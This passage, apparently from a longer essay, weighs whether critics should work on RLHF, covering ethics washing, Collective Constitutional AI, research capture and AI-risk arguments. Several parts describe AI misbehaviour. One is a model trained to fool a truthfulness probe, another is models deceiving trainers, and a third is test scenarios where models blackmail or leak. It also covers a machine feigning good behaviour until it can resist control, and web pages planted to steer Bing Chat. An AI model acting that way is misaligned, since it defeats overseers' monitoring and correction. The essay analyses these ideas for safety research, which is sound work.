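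Not everything in the 40 grows with use. A company doesn't take a writer's work again each time somebody subscribes, though subscriptions may pay for the next round of collecting. The company's power and its demand for cheap labelling more plausibly grow with sales.

### Ethics washing and complicity

People sometimes use "ethics washing" for the whole argument, but it is the narrower charge that a company uses ethics work for appearance and changes nothing it builds or sells. *Economies of Virtue* (2022) describes ethics boards, in-house ethics teams and grants for ethics research as a new industrial agenda. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) warns that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics may do something similar to each other, invoking the other field's concerns as "rhetorical cover" while keeping their own methods and priorities.

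The charge of ethics washing mostly fails against RLHF itself, because RLHF does change the product. InstructGPT's summaries, for example, were more accurate. A company could still mislead people by presenting the fall in open racism after RLHF as a cure for bias in general. But the fault would then lie in the company's description, and an expert who worked on the model would be well placed to correct it.

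A separate charge, complicity, holds that taking part in a wrongful business is wrong whatever the effect, so no study of trust or sales could refute it. Someone who keeps honest books for a dealer in stolen goods shares in the wrong, even if the dealer would sell just as much without them. But an AI company also depends on its paying customers and on the universities that train its engineers, so anyone who refuses RLHF work on these grounds needs to explain how much involvement makes someone complicit. Bender's refusal to discuss a job at Amazon fits this charge, but it fits several others equally well.

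### Consultation without power

In participation washing, a company or government consults the people a system affects but gives them no power over it. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three things called participation. People participate as *work* when they label data, often unpaid and without noticing, as when they click on traffic lights to prove they aren't robots. They participate by *consultation* when designers ask for their views in a short project. Participation as *justice* means a long partnership that benefits both sides.

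Consultation has sometimes been used to win acceptance for decisions that others had already made. In international development, planners used it to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Some cities came to require workshops before approving a building project, but these could turn into performances in which the experts ignored what residents had asked for. Sloane and colleagues also give an economic reason to expect the same from AI companies. Software is profitable because a company can sell it in new places at little extra cost, but proper consultation costs money in every new place, so it is cheaper to consult one group early and then sell to everybody.

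Ahmed's essay *We Will Not Be Pacified by Participation*, in the magazine *Science for the People*, compares such projects to the works councils that American industrialists proposed in 1919 as a substitute for unions. On one council, at a farm-equipment maker, workers and managers had equal numbers of votes. They tied whenever the workers asked for a raise, and the company president broke the ties. Members could discuss how to keep the lunchroom milk colder, but not major changes to the pace of work. The company also learned from the council which workers were likely to cause trouble.

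Participation of this kind can still improve a product. *Power to the People?* (2022) recounts how large American companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office technology. Customers benefited, but the people who helped with the design didn't necessarily, and they were very unlikely to gain power.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed Constitutional AI, an extension of RLHF in which engineers train a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. The company normally supplies the list, but *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public supplied it. Five of the paper's seven authors did the work at Anthropic and the other two at its outside partner, the Collective Intelligence Project.

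A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The company didn't track race, so it couldn't balance the sample on it. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But about four in ten hadn't, and chatbots may affect them too.

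According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on statements about how the chatbot should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything it judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

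To choose among these, software sorted the participants into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people, according to how they had voted. Each statement s then received a score, which multiplies together the share of each group g that agreed with it:

score(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over all groups g.

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which would have just missed the cutoff of 0.723. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree, about 79% of all participants are in favour, but the score is only 0.475. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which is generally favourable to the experiment, cautions that it involves a kind of majority rule. The formula is stricter than majority rule, because the smaller group can block what the larger one wants.

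But the formula protects only the groups the software finds. Suppose 5% of the people in each group speak a dialect that the model treats badly, and all of them object to a statement. Their objection lowers agreement in each group by at most five percentage points, so a popular statement still passes. They also can't get a principle of their own adopted unless most people in both groups support it.

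Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the 95 highest-scoring ideas from the public, partly because training was more likely to succeed with a list of similar length.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The model with the public's rules showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did as well as the other on language, mathematics, and tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from what the public had asked for. But the model did change, which rules out ethics washing in the narrow sense.

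Whether Anthropic's exercise was participation washing is harder to judge. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) rate such projects on their goal, the range of people involved, what is at stake and the form of participation. Their scale runs from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. Ordinary RLHF gets the lowest rating, consultation, on all four. Exercises like Anthropic's reach inclusion for their goal and range of people, but stay at consultation for stakes and form. Participants could influence how the chatbot talked, but they had little say over whether a company should build the model, what else it should learn from, what customers could use it for, or whether to release it.

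Suresh and colleagues also object that Anthropic kept the principles with wide agreement and dropped divisive ones, such as those on whether the model should put the individual or the collective good first. The model will still answer users who raise these divisive questions, and the company's other training choices will determine how it answers.

The team's ruling on relevance had a similar effect. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because no list of principles could make the model do that. This was sensible engineering, but it meant that the format determined what the public could ask for, much as the works council's agenda did. In the team's favour, they listed their own judgement calls and published the anonymised votes and the code. A company that wanted only a show of consultation would have had little reason to publish material that critics could use to check its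 work.

Anthropic lists greater transparency among the exercise's benefits in a memo, on the grounds that a company can disclose a model's values in plain language. That is a fair claim about the principles, but it doesn't extend to the training text or the people who label data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also gives the exercise some credit, treating the public model's results as pointing towards a more democratic kind of alignment. So the first two links of the chain held in this case, at least in a mild form. The exercise is not evidence that a thousand people's votes led a customer to buy Claude or an official to drop a rule.

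In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, says public input matters because generative AI is already shaping how people work and communicate and will continue to. If that's true, some public influence is clearly better than none. Critics who think the spread of AI is still open to dispute would say the project conceded the most important question, whether AI should spread, before anyone voted.

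### Capture and the choice of questions

Capture starts earlier, when companies shape what researchers study. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, made the best-known case for this in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies own, rather than from scientific breakthroughs. Universities that want to study modern AI therefore depend on the companies they might need to criticise. She compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished scientists who dissented.

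Whittaker writes, in a passage the sociologist Antonio Casilli quoted on a mailing list, that companies fund and promote "their weakest critics", often in AI ethics, who take the industry's present form for granted. She also criticises "bias bounties", rewards for people who find prejudice in a system, which she says treat discrimination as a bug and make elite engineers the judges of it. A workshop that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised gives her some support. Its organisers asked how to design bias bounties with queer people in mind, and participants also questioned who owned the bounties, whose incentives they served and whether they worked.

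A company can shift the balance of published research in its favor without any researcher being dishonest. Suppose ten researchers each write two papers a year, and five of them are friendly to the industry and five hostile. The company gives the friendly five enough money to write four papers each. Friendly papers rise from 10 out of 20 to 20 out of 30, though no researcher has changed their mind. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Joe Bak-Coleman and his co-authors list such selective funding and promotion among the mechanisms of influence, along with selective publishing and a selective focus on some causes of harm. They point out that regulation usually needs researchers to notice a harm, show what causes it and propose a remedy at a reasonable cost. An industry can intervene at each of those steps without committing fraud.

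Technology companies' funding of academic research is well documented. Stanford Politics (2020) reported that they had spent tens of millions of dollars over the previous decade on research into regulation and ethics, and that Google had funded more than 329 papers on technology regulation, antitrust law and ethical frameworks. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* describes corporate sponsorship of laboratories, faculty posts, graduate programmes and conferences, many of which also rely on the companies for data and computing.

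These figures show that companies had the opportunity to influence research, which is indirect evidence that they did. The count of 329 papers means little unless we know how many others appeared on the same subjects and whether they reached different conclusions. A better test would compare funded and unfunded work on the same question. Even a large difference wouldn't show whether the money changed researchers' conclusions or went to people who already held them, though either would count as capture in Whittaker's sense.

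Capture is a serious objection to relying on companies for research about companies. But it can be used to argue both for and against critics working on RLHF. If everyone with doubts refuses access, the people who understand these models best will be those with the fewest doubts. Whittaker asks scholars to confront the compromises openly, even though this is uncomfortable among colleagues. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, want researchers who do collaborate to "take responsibility for risks of bias". Both pieces of advice assume that some contact with companies will continue.

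### Does anyone relax?

The argument depends mostly on whether the public drops its guard when a company cites an expert, and the evidence for this is also indirect. Some of it concerns intentions. Ahmed quotes the Stanford researcher Gregory Falco, who proposed in 2019 that public participation could help people see AI as "an ethical and trustworthy city asset". Under his plan, residents would comment on a city's AI tools, another AI tool would sort the comments, and officials would decide. One of his examples was a Chicago police list that scored people by their supposed risk of violence, which he thought such a process could have made less biased. The police gave up the list a year after he wrote. Falco states his purpose unusually plainly, but his hope that consultation would improve AI's image isn't evidence of whether it would have.

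Expert help may also lend a company credibility with people other than customers and regulators. Bristow and colleagues report a complaint from people in AI ethics that the language of AI safety helps harmful companies recruit. If it does, a respected expert's name might matter most to a graduate choosing an employer.

Publicity about ethics can also backfire. When Google set out to expand its AI ethics work, the AI Now Institute carried Whittaker's reaction: "What on earth are they doing?" She thought the expansion looked like Google's desperate attempt to protect itself. Readers of her comment may have trusted Google less than if it had announced nothing.

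A direct test would give two groups of buyers or officials the same description of a product, name a respected critic as an adviser in only one version, and record what each group did. Asking how much they trusted the company wouldn't be enough, because people can report more trust and still buy nothing. The effect is plausible, particularly among officials who can't judge the technology themselves, but these cases don't show how large it is.

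### Replies, and the case for binding rules

The easiest reply to the legitimation argument is that a company whose critics refuse to help can recruit friendlier experts. Whittaker's remark about weak critics implies that companies already do. But if friendly experts lent a company as much credibility as critics do, critics would have no special credibility to withhold, and the argument would hardly apply to them in particular.

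A better reply is that experts can later withdraw their endorsement. Someone who has worked on a model and then denounces it in public may damage the company more than a critic who never worked on it. Whittaker's criticism of Google presumably carried more weight because she had worked there and had helped to organise the 2018 staff walkouts. But a retraction cancels the original endorsement only if the expert is free to speak, the same audience hears it, and it comes before customers have built the product into their work. Experts can negotiate their freedom to speak before they start, but they have little control over the other two conditions.

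The hardest objection for the critics to answer is that their legitimation argument against RLHF also seems to apply to nearly every safety improvement to a product that does some other harm. Seat belts made cars safer and so easier to accept, but they do nothing about exhaust fumes, which get worse if people drive more because they feel safe. Yet hardly anyone concludes that engineers should have refused to design seat belts.

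Critics can answer by distinguishing binding rules from voluntary help. A company can choose which expert advises it, publicise the flattering results and end the arrangement when it becomes expensive. A law or a union contract removes those choices. Ahmed's example is the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, who began working with unions in the early 1970s so that workers would have a say over new technology. The unions were to control the research. The projects strengthened the unions' bargaining position and contributed to a law that made managers disclose plans for new technology, including systems for monitoring workers. At one metalworks, researchers helped the staff discover that a planned production system would centralise control over their day. Managers attributed the staff's objections to "psychological resistance". The union organised against the system and stopped its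 installation, although Ahmed concedes that the workers still couldn't redesign it.

This answer works, but it changes the argument. Government approval probably reassures customers more than any professor's name, so a safer product can still gain trust and spread under binding rules. The rules do change who can insist on the safety measure and who can remove it. A critic who relies on the distinction is really objecting to the company's control, and credibility matters mainly because it helps the company keep that control.

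The distinction also leaves critics plenty of technical work. Regulators need people who know how reward models fail to write useful rules about covert bias, and unions need people who understand a system to bargain over it. Critics who refuse to advise Anthropic or OpenAI can consistently do very similar research for a regulator or a union. They can also consistently agree to help a company on enforceable terms, such as a right to publish or a power to delay a release, which is close to what Gebru asked for when she called for whistleblower protection and outside oversight.

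Suresh and colleagues propose something in between, which is to put power closer to where people use the model. They doubt that the public can ever have much control over a general-purpose model, even one that a government or an open-source group runs, because it serves no particular community. A teacher can judge a tutoring program for her own classroom far better than she can rank "being respectful" against "conveying clear intentions" for the whole world. In their hypothetical medical example, patients' organisations pool recordings of different dialects and accents, use them to adapt a speech-recognition model, and audit it for the risks their members face. Patients and staff at each clinic then decide whether to use the tool. This would give people real power to refuse, and it addresses the kind of dialect harm that ordinary RLHF tends to miss. It wouldn't satisfy a critic whose main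 objection is to the companies' growth, because a clinic that accepts the tool may still be building on a large company's model.

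## Whether RLHF made chatbots easier to sell

Critics who object mainly to the growth of AI companies have another reason not to work on RLHF, since it may have caused some of that growth. Few companies would put a base model in front of customers, because it may respond to a question about refunds with more questions or an insult. If RLHF turned base models into something people would pay for, the researchers who thought they were making the models safer were also developing a product. This argument applies to researchers regardless of how well known they are.

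Harm critics and some AI safety researchers both argue that RLHF made chatbots easier to sell. The critics expect more sales to cause more of the harms that RLHF can't fix. The safety researchers worry that money from chatbots pays for larger models, so that dangerous ones arrive before anyone knows how to control them. Both arguments depend on RLHF having made chatbots easier to sell than other training methods would have.

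### Alignment as product development

Jessica Dai, whose position is close to the harm critics', made the argument in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. She doesn't believe most people at OpenAI are there only to get rich, and she calls their interest in the technology and its effects on society genuine. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have to sell something, and she thinks this often turns alignment work into "product development in disguise". She describes focus groups as the original form of RLHF.

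She finds "helpful, honest and harmless" reasonable aims for a chatbot, and notes that Anthropic's marketing pages were full of its alignment work. It is easier to pick values that make a generally useful product than values that would somehow prevent a disaster, and easier to average the raters' opinions than to deal with their disagreements. A general product also has to suit many customers, so companies have an incentive to restrict it as little as possible. OpenAI planned to give ChatGPT a minimal set of rules that customers could adjust.

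Dai finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main directions in alignment research suit the companies' products so well. This could happen without bad faith, because a company choosing among ideas for making a model safer will probably first fund the ones that customers also like. Those ideas can still be useful. When InstructGPT's rate of invented claims in summaries and similar tasks fell by about half, the model became both easier to sell and less misleading.

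Dai is also more moderate than her best-known phrase suggests. She says she isn't asking the companies to stop or researchers to leave alignment, and she accepts that these methods may help with concrete harms. She concludes that we shouldn't rely on people who profit from AI to prevent its catastrophes. That is a reason to distrust a company's account of RLHF, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should refuse to work on it.

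Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, has made a harsher criticism. According to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said in 2026 that Anthropic had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" while neglecting ordinary chatbot errors. Her complaint is about advertising, but RLHF could raise sales without any advertising because customers can see that the answers have improved.

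### Objections from people who fear advanced AI

Some people who fear advanced AI go further than Dai. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt (2024) argued against taking technical safety jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. One reason he gave was that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products. He also argued that managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work, and that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit, lobby and sell. He shares some of the harm critics' complaints, and urged employees to expose copied training data, exploited workers and pollution.

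80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and lists jobs it considers valuable, disagreed. In the discussion of *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, it said that working at these companies could be the best step for some of its readers, even in roles outside safety. But it had trouble telling safety work from product work in its own listings. Remmelt had earlier complained to it about some of them, and it removed one, for a software engineer on a "human data team", because the job looked more concerned with capabilities than it had when first listed.

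Remmelt also quoted its view that aligning existing language models probably makes them more useful without making them more dangerous, and asked what this was based on. One of RLHF's developers had tried to answer much the same question a year earlier.

### Christiano's defence of his own work

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and for a time led the team applying it to language models, before leaving at the start of 2021. In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, he published a defence of that work.

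He thought the simplest workable way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, judge what a model does and train it towards what they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because the consequences of an action can be hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do damage faster than anyone could correct it. He wanted to work on those problems, but before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong once it worked.

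Building a basic version would let researchers study failures they could otherwise only argue about. More ambitious proposals use the same parts. In "debate", for instance, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, whose verdicts become the training signal. He also thought people who had already turned one theory into working software would be better at doing it again.

Christiano then responded to the objection that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so hastens dangerous capabilities. He said RLHF didn't yet matter much to anybody's income, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, engineers had cruder fixes for obvious faults, and others would have developed RLHF anyway. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it useless, and compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will resent taxes more. He argued that a delay might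 not last, because people would underestimate AI for longer and spending would then rise faster from a lower base.

This last reply works better against safety researchers than against harm critics. If a later rush cancels out a pause, the pause may not help someone worried about a dangerous system in 2035, but it would still have given critics of current harms a few years with fewer false answers and fewer underpaid labellers.

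Another objection was that RLHF hides problems, because a model trained for raters' approval learns to avoid the faults they can see but keeps the rest. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that they can also deliberately use a weak rater and have a stronger one check the results, which produces realistic examples of the failures they want to study. He doubted that companies without RLHF would look for a more fundamental solution, and expected them to use another superficial fix.

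One participant in the discussion gave a more specific version of the worry. Suppose engineers train a model by rewarding it whenever a probe that reads its internal activity estimates that it is being truthful. They then train a second model to copy the first one's text exactly. Both models write the same things, but the first may have learned internal habits that fool the probe, while the second was never rewarded for fooling it. On this view, a model trained only to imitate text is easier to understand and monitor than one trained to raise a score. Christiano thought that most of the changes people blamed on reinforcement learning came from supervised training, which is training by imitation. He considered RLHF probably no less safe than equally useful alternatives, but called the question complicated.

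Other critics thought that training on human evaluations would ultimately fail, so a first step toward it was worth nothing. Christiano agreed that this would be a powerful argument if true. He thought the existing arguments could make it plausible that models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple precautions, but could not raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

Most of the follow-up research he had planned, including debate, didn't work well until models were about a hundred times larger than he had expected. The objection he found most persuasive was that safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to build RLHF and spent those years on methods that worked with small models.

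### Ten billion dollars, in guesses

Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research, was baffled by the claim that RLHF had little effect on anyone's income. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF.

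Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned how much Habryka was counting as AI investment. Habryka's guess for the total in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spend internally. On those figures, ChatGPT's share is

10 / 500 = 2% at the low end, and 10 / 200 = 5% at the high end.

Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that a rise of 2% to 5% would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. If progress were strictly proportional to spending, one year with 2% to 5% more money would produce between 1 and 2.6 extra weeks of progress (0.02 × 52 and 0.05 × 52). Christiano's one-year figure is lower, presumably because he expected diminishing returns on the extra spending.

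Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and guessed that this made each dollar three to five times as harmful. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had started a much worse race, and he expected extra investment in one year to lead to more in later years.

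| Quantity (all guesses) | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Investment that ChatGPT added | About $10 billion | Plausible, on Habryka's broad definition |
| Total AI investment in 2023 | $200–500 billion | No figure of his own |
| How much sooner AGI comes because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | At least half | Small |

Another participant thought the estimate of total AI investment was far too high. If a company spent $50 billion a year, with two dollars going to equipment for every dollar of pay and an average salary of $300,000, it would have to employ about 55,000 people on AI. The large technology companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 staff each. The participant guessed that all the major companies together spent $50 billion, which would make Habryka's $10 billion a fifth of the total. But Habryka had defended his figure as a share of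 the total. He guessed that about a quarter of all AI investment depended on which products succeeded, and that ChatGPT could account for 8% to 20% of that quarter. A smaller total would therefore reduce the $10 billion without changing the percentage.

All these estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's guesses imply that RLHF brought AGI forward by four to eight weeks or more. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations, in which case RLHF's contribution was small. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over about four years, and 0.3% of four years is roughly four days. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much RLHF added to the chatbot, which better investment figures wouldn't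 settle.

UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. If RLHF made that possible, it exposed a very large number of people to confident false statements. That harm doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, or whether it ever does, so forecasts of its arrival matter little to critics of language-model harms.

### Two disputed comparisons

Comparing ChatGPT with GPT-3, as Habryka did at first, is a poor way to judge RLHF because OpenAI had also improved the underlying model between the two. ChatGPT was also free, had a simple chat window, and had been trained to hold a conversation. Christiano thought most of the excitement about ChatGPT came from these differences and from the public not knowing how good language models had already become.

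Two other OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, are more alike. The first had supervised training, while the second, released a few days before ChatGPT, also had reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons in which the newer model was better by a real but modest amount. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI used the best data available each time it trained a model and may have made other improvements.

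A bigger difficulty is that text-davinci-002 seems to have learned partly by imitating model outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, so human ratings went into both models. Comparing them can suggest how much a reward model and reinforcement learning add to that kind of imitation, but not how much human feedback adds overall. If the supervised method works nearly as well as RLHF, as Christiano believed, working on it would also help sales nearly as much, which is a problem for anyone who refuses to work on RLHF in order not to improve the product.

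Average quality on ordinary tasks may also be the wrong measure, because a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about the worst answers hostile users can get out of it. Two models could score almost the same on a standard test while only one was safe for a well-known company to release.

Microsoft's Bing Chat, also known as Sydney, seemed to test this in February 2023, when it became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations, without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method after RLHF had produced a chatbot that wasn't commercially viable. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone, its failures would stay much worse than ChatGPT's.

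That conclusion rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained the system, and Bing Chat differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, a newer model. It searched the web, so users could plant pages to steer it. It also repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither of those had been through RLHF, which suggests that poor training data was partly to blame. ChatGPT also had a filter for toxic text, built from the Kenyan workers' labels. Microsoft's quick fix was to limit the length of conversations, much the kind of crude measure that Christiano had expected companies to use.

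Habryka's view is still defensible. RLHF may do more to prevent disasters than to raise average quality, and a cautious company may not launch a chatbot without that protection. A proper test would train one base model with and without RLHF at equal cost, release both versions to the public, and compare their sales and scandals. Without such a test, the evidence supports a modest effect on quality but does not settle the effect on sales.

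### Human ratings since 2023

In 2023 Dai gave a simple description of the field, in which people compared answers to train ChatGPT and an AI system compared them to train Claude. Since 2024 developers have also relied increasingly on rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct or code passes its tests.

The leading companies don't publish how much of their training in 2025 and 2026 relied on human ratings, so any percentage would be a guess. It's also unclear what to count, because a few thousand careful human comparisons might use little computing power and still determine what an AI rater prefers in millions of others. But if human ratings matter less now than they did in 2022, refusing to work on them withholds less from a company. Much of a coding assistant's commercial value probably comes from automatic tests, which few people would call safety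 work.

### Whether models get safer as they get more capable

If safety work is really capability work under another name, models should become safer more or less automatically as they become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests into a single score for each model, weighting the tests to best capture how the models differed. Then they compared the models' order on this score with their order on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean an identical order, 0% no relation, and −100% the reverse order.

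Two of the tests measured how much people like a model's answers, which is close to what RLHF trains for. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, had a 62.1% correlation with capability. MT-Bench, where a model grades conversations in a way meant to match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. People apparently prefer capable models, so training a model for approval is very close to training it to be a better product.

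Ren and colleagues also describe the argument that alignment has become "business alignment", because the preferences in question are about summaries, code and copy-editing. They list it among the intuitive arguments that nobody should trust without measurements, though their own measurements fit it well. But they found that some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench. Much of what people like must therefore come from the original training on text, which supports Christiano's view.

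Results differed on other safety tests, so a company can't count on flattery and bias disappearing as its models grow. More capable models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them (a correlation of −66.8%, on a test where a higher score means less flattery). Three tests of bias correlated only weakly with capability, between −37.3% and 33.2%.

Newer research has made the tests look less reliable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. A company could therefore announce that its chatbot had become fairer when it had mostly become better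 at reasoning.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar weakness in safety tests for agents, which are models that act through software tools. One test asks a model to say whether a record of an agent's behaviour is unsafe, and scores it with F1, a measure that combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its alarms are right. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

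F1 = (2 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

That beats five of the 21 real models. F1 also correlated strongly with general knowledge (0.76 with one standard exam), while the ability to recognise harmless records hardly did (0.16). In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. The study was exploratory and covered models released in 2024 and 2025. Small samples call for caution, because a strong trade-off between two tests appeared with seven models but had vanished with eighteen.

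Several other results point to a gap between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' tendency to use dangerous capabilities and found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's safety and its score on LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. PropensityBench used Arena votes as a measure of general ability, though a year earlier Ren and colleagues had examined them as a common test of alignment.

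*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested much newer systems on how they apply human rights to people's actual circumstances. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.09 points lower on safety. Between two Gemini models, capability rose by 0.61 and safety by only 0.11. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general improvement would predict. Some safety work therefore does seem to do more than improve capability.

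These studies should reassure a safety researcher more than a harm critic, because they compare safety with capability and don't measure sales. A bank will pay for a chatbot that doesn't leak account details, even if it is no better at mathematics than its rivals. The engineers who prevent those leaks haven't brought AGI closer by making the model smarter, though the bank's money may help pay for the next model. A critic who opposes the company's growth can still object to their work because it helped the company win a customer.

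## Why many of these critics reject advanced-AI risk

Many critics of language-model harms want AI companies to grow more slowly but refuse to ally with people who warn that AI could one day kill everybody. Some say that language models don't understand anything, so the frightening scenarios have no basis. Some object that talk of what AI "wants" or "decides" lets its makers escape blame. Others trace the worry to ideas about the far future that they find repugnant, or think that warnings about an all-powerful product help to sell it. These arguments are independent of one another and of the complaint that talk of future risk distracts from present harms.

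### The 2023 reply to the "pause" letter

All four arguments appear in some form in the statement that Bender, Gebru and their listed co-authors published through DAIR on 31 March 2023. It was a response to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 2,000 people signed it within days, including Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on AI, and Elon Musk.

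The critics agreed with more of the letter than their tone suggests. They backed its call for watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic media from real, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology executives shouldn't decide how AI develops, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley money shouldn't either. They wanted the people these systems affect to have a say, including migrants who face automated border controls and artists whose work companies have copied.

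They rejected the letter's concern with future "powerful digital minds" and its advice that society prepare to adapt to the disruption AI will cause. In their view, nobody has to adapt, because companies choose to race to build larger models for profit, and regulation can change those choices. They also objected that debating only the speed of the race takes the race itself for granted.

They asked for laws instead of a pause. These laws would require companies to tell people when media is synthetic, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' outputs. None of these proposals depends on whether advanced AI is possible. A safety researcher could support them all, since outsiders can hardly judge how dangerous a model is without knowing its training data and design. But the critics called the digital minds "imaginary" without arguing that AI could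 never escape human control. Although that is understandable in a one-page statement, it leaves Bengio's worry unanswered.

### What the case for the risk claims

Whittaker was blunter in 2023, when she called the risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes her remark and complains that AI ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely explain which step of the argument fails. Olle Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who teaches AI ethics but whose sympathies, he admits, lie mostly with AI safety. He sets out the steps as follows:

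- (1a) It is possible to build a machine vastly better than a human at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world.
- (1b) People could build one in the not-too-distant future.
- (2) Unless its makers align its goals closely with human values, the machine may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

If all three premises are true, anyone who keeps building more capable AI without solving the problem in (2) risks disaster. Because the conclusion is only that a risk exists, a critic has to show that at least one premise is false or very unlikely, rather than just uncertain, to defeat the argument.

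In support of (1a), Häggström points out that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, one small change at a time. That search probably did not find the best possible design, and engineers can copy the method while also using the brain as a template. The argument assumes that thinking is a kind of information processing, which some philosophers deny. It also gives stronger support for the possibility of a mind better than ours than for a *vastly* better one.

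The timing in (1b) is much less certain. An ambitious forecast from 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about thirty years away. By 2024, people at and around the leading companies commonly expected extreme events within ten years. Häggström gives their view some weight, although many of them benefit when investors believe it. He mainly argues that nobody knows such systems are close, but that it would be reckless to plan as though they were certainly decades off.

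His case for (2) comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and from Bostrom, and has two parts. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so the AI that makes paperclips could be brilliant. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that machines with very different final goals would adopt many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping anyone from changing their goals. A machine whose goals people would object to also has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

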